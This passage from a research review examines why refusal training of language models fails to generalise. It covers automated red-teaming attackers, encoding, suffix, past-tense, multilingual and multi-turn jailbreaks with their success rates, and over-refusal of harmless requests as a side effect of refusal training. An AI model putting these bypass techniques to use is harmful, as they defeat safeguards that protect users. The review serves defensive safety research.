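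The classifier, Llama-Guard-2, also strongly influences the results because it rewards the attacker, selects the training prompts and scores the tests. The researchers repeated the search with another classifier and again found more varied prompts than with a plain GFlowNet, but that experiment did not measure protection.

The most important gap is that Yun and colleagues' six tests of general ability do not measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The final training set consists of refusals, and other studies found that models trained only on refusals soon refuse almost everything. Scores on the six tests barely changed, and accuracy on GSM8K's school mathematics rose from 9.9% to 11.5%, so this model was evidently not refusing everything.

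Greater variety could make this problem worse, because it teaches the model to refuse more kinds of request. One of the paper's examples of a successful attack is a question about the standard treatment for tetanus, which the classifier flagged as specialised advice. Learning to refuse this question raises a model's defence rate but makes it less useful and no safer. Some of the advantage of Active Attacks may therefore come from the model refusing more prompts of every kind, and measuring how much would require a test on harmless prompts.

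### Measuring variety

Prompts can vary in wording, in the harm they ask for, and in the type of attack. Rephrasing a question about a neighbour's address changes the wording, asking about tax fraud instead changes the harm, and putting the question into a role-play scene changes the type of attack. A set of prompts can vary in one of these ways but not the others. For example, Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) found in *AutoRed* that prompts made by rewriting existing ones stay close to the originals in meaning.

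Researchers usually convert each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then average the *cosine distance* between pairs. Yun and colleagues found that this can be high even when nearly all the prompts ask for the same kind of harm. They propose *categorical distance*, which uses the classifier's 11 harm categories plus one for prompts it considers harmless. Two prompts are at distance 0 if they share a category and 1 if they don't, so the average is

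1 − Σ s_c²

where s_c is the share of prompts in category c. This is the chance that two randomly chosen prompts belong to different categories. It is 0.83 for prompts spread evenly over six categories, and 0.18 if 90% are in one category and 10% in another. The measure ignores the type of attack, and adding some harmless prompts to a set of harmful ones can raise it.

On Qwen2.5-1.5B, Active Attacks found prompts in six of the 11 harm categories. None of the paper's examples from the main run on that model involve self-harm or weapons of mass destruction. A run with a different classifier found a prompt about suicide, so the choice of classifier may affect which harms the attacker finds.

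In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) instead group successful prompts by similarity and count the groups. Their attacker is a GFlowNet with a more stable training objective. They tested it in the same way on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, but trained the target on a fixed refusal sentence rather than its own responses. The last column of the table shows how often the new attacker's prompts still succeeded after the target trained on prompts from each source.

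| Source of training prompts | Success before training | Distinct attacks in 1,024 prompts | New attacker's success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet | 94% | 18 | 23% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66% | 33 | 83% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7% | 75 | 56% |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 93% | 134 | 0.8% |

The older GFlowNet's prompts succeeded 0.03% of the time against a target trained on the new attacker's prompts, while the new attacker's prompts succeeded 23% of the time against a target trained on the older GFlowNet's. Yun and colleagues had found the same asymmetry.

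The number of distinct attacks does not predict protection on its own. Rainbow Teaming and Jailbreak-R1, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning on several other models, produced more distinct attacks than the older GFlowNet, but training with them gave much less protection against the newer GFlowNet. The two GFlowNets use the same base model and a similar reward, so they probably produce similar prompts. A training set seems to protect best when it is varied and similar to the attacks used in the test.

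The measures also rank prompt sets differently. By average cosine distance, Stable-GFlowNet's prompts (0.48) are less varied than Rainbow Teaming's (0.79), although they contain four times as many distinct attacks. The average can be low when a set has one large group of similar prompts and many small groups. The number of distinct attacks also depends on the grouping method. One method sorted 79 successful Jailbreak-R1 prompts into 78 groups, and another sorted them into eight.

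### Fewer requests with the same amount of data

Prompts from different attackers differ in more than variety, so a cleaner experiment would change the variety and keep the amount of data fixed. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) come close to this in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*. They study an attack that splits a request into unusual tokens without changing its text, which can weaken a model's refusals. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to respond to these unusual splits as it responds to the normal one, so the model again supplied its own targets.

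The full run used 320 harmful requests, mixed with harmless ones, and eight random splits of each request. Other runs used subsets of the requests. For each subset, one run kept eight splits per request, and another used more splits to match the full run's number of training sequences. The table gives attack success rates, in percent, on held-out requests from AdvBench, the source of the harmful training requests, and on plain requests from WildJailbreak.

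| Requests kept | AdvBench, splits added | AdvBench, eight splits | WildJailbreak, splits added | WildJailbreak, eight splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.2 | 2.2 | 16.1 | 16.1 |
| Half | 5.7 | 5.9 | 20.1 | 25.3 |
| A quarter | 6.4 | 5.4 | 21.8 | 20.6 |
| An eighth | 20.6 | 6.0 | 39.9 | 17.8 |

Extra versions of the same requests did not make up for having fewer distinct requests. Before training, the attack succeeded 39.4% of the time on AdvBench and 32.4% on WildJailbreak. Training on an eighth of the requests, but the full number of sequences, gave about half as much protection on AdvBench as training on all of them, and left the model no safer on WildJailbreak than before training.

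The runs with eight splits complicate this conclusion, because training on only 40 harmful requests still worked fairly well without the extra splits. The large loss of protection therefore came from training on many variants of a few requests. The extra splits also did more damage to the model's mathematics. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 26 points with them and 16 without, compared with 7.5 in the full run. This may be partly because adding splits reduced the weight on the term that preserves normal behaviour.

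When the researchers trained the model's internal activations instead of its outputs, the number of requests hardly mattered. Each run used one model and one random seed. The experiment is good evidence against splitting existing requests differently as an easy substitute for adding new ones. Rewording a request changes it more than splitting it differently does, so reworded prompts might help more.

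### Training on one type of attack

Prompts that cover many kinds of harm may not help if they all use the same type of attack. Ge and colleagues compared MART's attacker with a search method that adds a usually ungrammatical string of characters to the end of a harmful request. These suffixes drew the most harmful responses in the first round but became much less effective once the target had been fine-tuned. Training on them brought only a "mediocre" improvement on the in-house test, whose prompts are in ordinary language.

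The researchers point out that the strings are easy to recognise because they are strange and always come at the end, so the target may have learned to react to the strings themselves. But the search reuses one suffix for many requests, so both the type of attack and the small number of different suffixes could have contributed to the poor result.

Results for other kinds of defence are mixed. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that selects and rescales some of a model's attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. On average, it rejected 96.4% of attacks when trained only on plain harmful requests, 97.2% when trained only on suffix attacks, and 96.6% when trained on three families of attack. Variety may have made little difference because this method changes much less of the model than fine-tuning does, leaving less room to learn the surface features of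 an attack. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) studied classifiers that monitor other models for misbehaviour. Training them on more kinds of failure improved detection of some unfamiliar kinds but did little for others, and sometimes made detection worse.

Even a set that covers many harms and styles can leave gaps, as the re-run Rainbow Teaming attack showed.

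Developers can get more varied prompts by assigning the attacker's task instead of letting the attacker choose it. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), each input contains a specific harmful goal and a suggested way to disguise it. The attacker tended to follow both, so its prompts stayed varied, although reinforcement learning made them slightly less varied than the untrained model's. For GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues turned a wide range of ordinary training tasks into attack scenarios, for example by letting the attacker edit a file that the target reads partway through its work. They also found that attacks developed against one model often fail on another, so developers can also collect different prompts by running the attacker against several models.

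## Why refusals may not carry over to requests in another form

Any training set, however varied, will leave out some forms of request that the model can understand. Researchers have offered three main explanations for why a model that refuses a request in one form may answer it in another. Most of their evidence comes from finished chat models trained with several methods and data sources, so it bears only indirectly on fine-tuning with self-generated responses. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the reasons for these failures as still insufficiently understood.

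### Safety training covers less than the model understands

Language models first learn from a huge range of text, and developers then use a much smaller set of prompts to teach them to refuse. As a result, a model can sometimes follow instructions in a form that its safety training never covered, which Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) call *mismatched generalisation* in *Jailbroken*. Their main example is Base64, a standard way to encode data as letters and digits. GPT-4 had probably learned Base64 from its original training text, but its safety training is unlikely to have included anything so unnatural.

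"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" tested about 30 attacks on 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests, with responses labelled by hand. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of encoded requests and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 to 38%, compared with 3% and 0% for plain requests. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3% of encoded requests, but this was because it could not read the code, and it could not answer a harmless encoded request either. These results are good evidence for the explanation that safety training does not cover every form of request a model can understand, which predicts that an attack will start to work once a model is capable enough to understand it.

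Claude v1.3 also shows that training against one type of attack can leave a model vulnerable to others. Anthropic had apparently trained it to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack failed. But for each of the 32 requests tested, at least one other attack worked.

Wei and colleagues also describe a different kind of failure, *competing objectives*, in which a prompt makes the model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to be safe. Instructions that ruled out the usual wording of a refusal worked on GPT-4 for 25% of requests, and the opposite instructions worked for none. The requests were not disguised, so unfamiliar form does not explain this result well. A tester can tell the two failures apart by removing the added instructions and leaving the form of the request unchanged.

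Combined attacks are harder to interpret. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) uses them to test mismatched generalisation, on the theory that a model may resist each attack alone and fail on an unfamiliar combination. But a combination also gives the attacker several chances at once. In the results of Wei and colleagues, two kinds of instruction and the encoding worked on GPT-4 for 22%, 25% and 34% of requests when used alone. If each kept the same independent chance in a combined prompt, at least one would work

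1 − (0.78 × 0.75 × 0.66) = 61%

of the time. The combination actually worked 56% of the time, so it added nothing beyond its parts. On Claude v1.3 the same calculation gives 48% and the combination worked 66% of the time, which hints at an extra effect, though 32 requests are too few to be sure.

Training a model on its own responses does not widen coverage, because the prompts stay the same. Google's fine-tuned Gemini, for example, had almost no protection on a task that its training did not include.

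### The model learns surface signs of an attack

A model can refuse correctly throughout training by reacting to features that merely tend to accompany harmful requests, such as openly criminal wording or the layout of a role-play prompt. It would then answer harmful requests that lack those features and refuse harmless ones that have them.

Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, tested the first of these predictions. They found that AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used sets of harmful requests, rely heavily on phrases such as "without getting caught", which people with bad intentions would rarely type. They had a language model rewrite the requests without such phrases while keeping the aim and the details. On AdvBench, the rewriting raised average attack success across ten models from 3.86% to 87.54%. On HarmBench, the average was 10.55% before the rewriting and 79.10% after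 it.

The size of the effect probably overstates how much wording matters, because the rewriting also moved real people and institutions into invented settings, and fictional framing is itself an attack. A cleaner test would change only the wording.

Golchin and Wetter also found that many AdvBench requests are near-copies of one another. At one similarity threshold, only about 11% of its 520 requests were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school mathematics questions. A model that refuses all of AdvBench has therefore been tested on far fewer than 520 distinct requests.

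Evidence from both kinds of training supports the second prediction, about harmless requests. Wei and colleagues found that Claude v1.3 refused a harmless request written in the role-play formats. After training on its own responses, Gupta and colleagues' 8B model began to refuse most harmless look-alikes. A gap in coverage would not explain these refusals, so refusals of harmless prompts in a familiar style are the best way to distinguish the two explanations.

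Refusals may fail to carry over because the training prompts left out some forms of request, because the model learned to react to surface signs in the prompts it did see, or for both reasons. These problems call for different remedies. Adding harmless prompts that resemble the adversarial ones may correct a reaction to style, but it gives the model no practice with a form of harmful request it has never seen.

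### Training changes mainly the first words of a response

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly teaches a model how to begin its responses. Given 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The researchers also added short refusal phrases to the start of responses from the version of the model without safety training. Its rate of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. A model can therefore look fairly safe if it has only learned to open with a refusal.

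The probability of a harmful response made of tokens h₁, h₂ and so on is

p(h₁, h₂, … | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(h₂, … | x, h₁).

Training can bring this close to zero by reducing only the first factor. The second factor, the chance of continuing a harmful answer once it has begun, may stay high. To measure it, the researchers started the safety-trained model's response with the first tokens of a harmful answer. The model had refused all the plain requests, but it responded harmfully 42.1% of the time after five such tokens and 57.0% after forty.

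They then fine-tuned the model on 256 *recovery examples*, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training cases, the refusal came directly after the request, and in the other half it came after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They also trained the model on harmless prompts paired with its own answers, and its score on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The table gives attack success in percent.

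| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Response begun with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Response begun with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Automated suffixes, first test set | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Automated suffixes, AdvBench | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Changed sampling settings, first test set | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Changed sampling settings, second test set | 84.3 | 1.0 |

The first two rows test almost exactly what the model was trained to do. The suffix attacks are better evidence because the recovery examples did not include them. Their success fell by between 50% and about 70%, so shallow refusals seem to be only part of the reason suffixes work.

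Self-generated responses are a poor source of recovery examples. Let q be the chance that the model begins a harmful answer to some prompt, and s the chance that it then turns back and refuses. If the judge accepts those recoveries, they make up

q s / (1 − q + q s)

of the accepted responses. With s at 2%, that is about one response in 50 when q is 50%, and one in 5,000 when q is 1%. As the model gets better at opening with a refusal, recoveries disappear from its training data. Qi and colleagues make a similar point about reinforcement learning, where a model that always starts with a refusal is almost never penalised for what it would have written after a harmful start. A developer would need to insert the harmful openings deliberately.

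Some direct evidence of this weakness comes from models trained on their own responses. Shah and colleagues gave reasoning models a chain of thought that already leaned towards answering, and most of the models that had been trained on their own refusals of the plain request followed that reasoning.

Shallowness cannot explain why a model begins to answer a reworded request, because the model generates the helpful opening itself, without anyone altering it.

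### Requests in the past tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, tested a very small change of form by rewording harmful requests as questions about the past. They used 100 requests from JailbreakBench in ten categories of harm. GPT-3.5 Turbo reworded each request 20 times, and the attack counted as successful if GPT-4 judged any of the resulting responses a full violation. They then repeated the experiment with the future tense. The table gives the percentage of requests on which each attack succeeded.

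| Target model | Plain request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0 | 27 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 53 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 74 | 25 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0 | 74 | 59 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6 | 82 | 39 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 | 83 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 88 | 61 |
| R2D2 | 23 | 98 | 94 |
| o1-mini | 3 | 84 | 45 |
| o1-preview | 2 | 78 | 56 |

Repeated attempts explain only part of the difference, because a single past-tense rewording worked on GPT-4o for 57% of requests. The measured success rate also depends on the judge, and for GPT-4o it was 65% instead of 88% when the judge required specific harmful details. R2D2's developers had trained it against automatically generated suffixes, but that training evidently gave it little protection against a change of tense.

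The researchers next fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with the same short refusal, and tested it on the other 50. They kept the refusals fixed and varied the number of ordinary conversations mixed in, from roughly 900 to 19,000.

| Share of refusals in the training data | Past-tense attack success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
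| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

A few hundred examples were enough to teach the model to refuse new requests in the past tense, which supports the coverage explanation. But the model might have learned to refuse based on a surface sign, the past tense itself. The harmless test requests don't rule this out, because they shared topics with the harmful ones and did not specifically test questions about the past. A test on harmless historical questions would settle this.

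The researchers supplied a fixed sentence as the refusal, so the experiment is evidence about refusal training in general. GPT-4o could probably have supplied safe responses of its own, since it avoided a full violation on 43 of the 100 requests at the first attempt. A developer would need a stricter judge to select them, because a response can fall short of a full violation and still contain something harmful.

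Andriushchenko and Flammarion hypothesize that models represent the same idea similarly across languages but differently across tenses. They also suggest that models treat questions about the past as more innocent than questions about the future. This fits the data better, since the past tense worked better than the future tense at getting around refusals on all ten models. The past tense worked less well for harassment, disinformation and sexual content. They suggest that telltale words survive the rewording in these requests and are often enough to prompt a refusal. This pattern would be expected if models rely on surface signs.

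Some questions are more innocent when asked about the past. OpenAI (2025) tested its own and Anthropic's models on 60 harmful questions in about 20 variations each. In one example it gives of a failure, Claude Opus 4 answered a question about tactics once used to promote racism with a list of discriminatory laws, propaganda and segregation that would fit in a history textbook. In another, OpenAI's o4-mini answered a question about how restaurants used to deceive health inspectors with advice that an owner could use today. The second is clearly a failure, but the first is at least debatable, so part of the measured gap may reflect disagreement about what counts as harmful.

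In the same tests, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 resisted most attacks, but the most effective one against them was rephrasing the request in the past tense. OpenAI's o3 resisted this attack better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more consistently vulnerable to it. By 2025, the weakness had shrunk in some models but had not disappeared.

On models from 2026, attack success varies with the model and the type of attack. *PAST2HARM* (2026) reports that past-tense wording still works on multimodal generation models, though not equally for every kind of harm. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) found that four older attacks succeeded at most 3.8% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, while a newer type still partly worked. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that the most effective type of attack differed between models. Simple persuasion, with one attempt and no feedback,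 succeeded 0.42% of the time on Fable 5 but 7.63% on Fable 5.1, so a later version is not necessarily more resistant to every type. The results on these chat models do not report past-tense questions separately, so they cannot show whether that wording still gets past refusals.

### Other languages

Andriushchenko and Flammarion contrasted changes of tense with changes of language, citing studies in which safety training in English carried over to other languages. Later results suggest that this transfer is uneven. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) tested three chat models on 572 harmful prompts translated into each of 14 languages. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 82.9% of the prompts in Yoruba, and Qwen2.5-7B with 74.9%.

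*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compared English prompts with translations and with versions that refer to local groups, institutions and events. Attack success on the Olmo model rose from 0% to 13.7% when the researchers translated HarmBench. Llama, however, was most vulnerable in English. The localised prompts exposed failures that translation alone missed, perhaps because a translated prompt keeps the people and places of the English original.

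Coverage and the model's knowledge of the language together explain some of this pattern. OpenAI noticed that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 sometimes resisted requests in rare languages such as Guarani because the models did not understand the requests, as GPT-3.5 Turbo had with encoded text. A model should be most vulnerable in languages that it understands well enough to give useful answers but in which it has had little training to refuse. To check this, a tester could ask harmless questions in each language and compare the quality of the answers with how often the model refuses harmful requests in that language.

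These figures describe models after their developers' usual safety training, so they do not show whether fine-tuning a model on its own English refusals would protect it in Yoruba. Generating the training responses in Yoruba could also be difficult, because a model that complies with 83% of harmful prompts produces few refusals to train on, and a judge that works well in English may misclassify them.

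### Conversations with several turns

Most of the training described so far uses single prompts, but a user can spread a request over a conversation. *Automating Deception* (2025) compared harmful requests with and without the preceding conversation. Including the conversation raised attack success by an average of 12.1 percentage points on GPT-4o and 1.0 on Claude 3 Haiku, while attack success on Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed close to zero. For offensive content, though, it made GPT-4o and GPT-5 Mini less likely to comply. The effect of extra turns therefore depends on both the model and the kind of harm.

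*ADVERSA* (2026) ran five multi-turn conversations with each of three models and recorded two successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, one on Gemini 3.1 Pro and one on GPT-5.2. Three of the four succeeded in the first round, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of multiple turns. It also ran too few conversations to rank the models, and Gemini faced fewer attacks than the others because the attacking model sometimes refused to write them.

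A long conversation is an unfamiliar form for a model trained on single prompts, which fits the coverage explanation. It also resembles a response that has already begun, since the model's earlier answers may lead towards a harmful one, which fits the idea of shallow refusals. A tester could separate the two explanations by keeping the final request and replacing the earlier turns with an equally long conversation about something else. If the attack still works, length is the problem, and if it fails, the attack depended on the content of the earlier turns.

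*ShallowDefend* (2026) proposes a defence for conversations that still places the decision early in the response but doesn't rely on a refusal phrase. The model first writes a short assessment, then an explicit decision that controls the rest of the response. After this training, the model's token probabilities differed from those of the unaligned version throughout the assessment, and most of all around the decision, so the training had changed more than the first few tokens. This is evidence about how the method works, but it doesn't show how well the method resists new attacks.

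### Reasoning about why a request is harmful

The main proposed remedy extends this idea by teaching the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained its o-series reasoning models in four steps:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. Give it prompts together with the relevant text of the safety policy, and sample its reasoning and answers.
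3. Filter these with a reward model that can see the policy, remove the policy from the prompts, and fine-tune the model on what remains.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, using the same reward model.

The model generates the reasoning itself, and the second and third steps are a form of context distillation that uses policy text instead of a refusal instruction. Unlike ThinkSafe, the method starts from a model without safety training, which therefore has to learn what is harmful from the policy text.

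In principle, this could help with all three problems. A model that restates an encoded request in its reasoning puts it into a familiar form. In OpenAI's example, o1 decodes a request, identifies the user's attempt to trick it, and refuses. Training on the rules themselves may also make a model rely less on surface signs than training on examples alone. Reasoning also delays the choice between helping and refusing beyond the first few words.

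OpenAI reports strong generalisation to situations outside the training data, but its announcement gives no separate figures for this. The announcement reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o at resisting jailbreaks and at answering harmless prompts. However, the models differ in much more than their safety training, and reinforcement learning followed the fine-tuning, so the comparison does not measure how much the self-generated reasoning contributed.

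The past-tense study independently tested a form of request that these models handled badly. The attack worked on o1-preview for 78% of requests according to GPT-4 and 50% according to the stricter judge, though the model's answers tended to be less specific than those of earlier models. Andriushchenko and Flammarion noticed that summaries of the model's reasoning often flagged a request as something that might be harmful, then treated it as acceptable because it was historical. The model misapplied the rules after identifying the possible harm, so more practice at spotting harm would not fix the error.

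The 2025 results are more favourable. OpenAI's o3 resisted past-tense requests much better than GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model OpenAI released around the same time. This suggests that reasoning helped, although OpenAI may also have added past-tense examples to o3's training after the weakness became public. But in a separate test, where models acted as tutors and were told not to give away answers, Claude Sonnet 4 did better with reasoning off than Claude Opus 4 did with reasoning on.

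Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, studied a version that uses reasoning from other models. They fine-tuned six small chat models on policy-based reasoning from seven teacher models, then tested them on three benchmarks that shared no prompts with the training data. The fine-tuned models still gave harmful responses, and larger teachers did not reliably produce safer students. These results are only moderately strong evidence about unfamiliar forms of request, because new prompts are not necessarily new types of attack.

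Those harmful responses were closer than the safe ones to what each model would have written before fine-tuning. Pathmanathan and Huang conclude that the old behaviour remains beneath the new reasoning. Some of the difference may come from the training data, since fine-tuning on policy-based refusals would make any such refusal differ from what the original model would have written.

Pathmanathan and Huang's most useful result for self-generated training is that the model's failures were inconsistent. When they sampled eight responses to each prompt, the model responded safely more than half the time to many prompts it had failed on a single attempt. Choosing the response least like the original model's cut attack success by about 30% on average, but lowered mathematics scores by 7.6% and MMLU scores by 11.4%. They did not test filtering the eight responses and training on the safe ones,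 which a developer could do instead because prompts with mixed results still yield safe responses.

Reasoning does not make a model safer unless the reasoning is about safety. Ghosal and colleagues report that attacks on one image-and-text model succeeded 19.13% of the time before it was trained to reason and 69.07% of the time afterward. Inserting a reminder to think safely when a reasoning step looked unsafe lowered the rate to 5.65%, and doing so in the first one to three steps was usually enough. Reminders to think again, with no mention of safety, did not work. The start of the reasoning appears to matter in much the same way as the start of the answer does in a model that answers without reasoning first, so a model could also learn to reason about safety only in its first few steps.

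The reasoning may not need to be elaborate or refer to a policy. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites a study in which simple reasoning gave comparable safety. Evidence that the model's own reasoning improves safety is also mixed. Removing it from ThinkSafe's training responses made one model less safe and another slightly safer.

The comparison between ThinkSafe and the policy-based *STAR-1*, by Wang, Tu and colleagues, doesn't show whether a policy helps, because the two datasets also differ in their prompts and in which model wrote the responses. To test this directly, researchers could have one model answer the same prompts twice, once with a policy and once with a plain refusal instruction. They could then fine-tune a copy of the model on each set of responses and compare the copies on requests in a language or tense that neither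 set contained.
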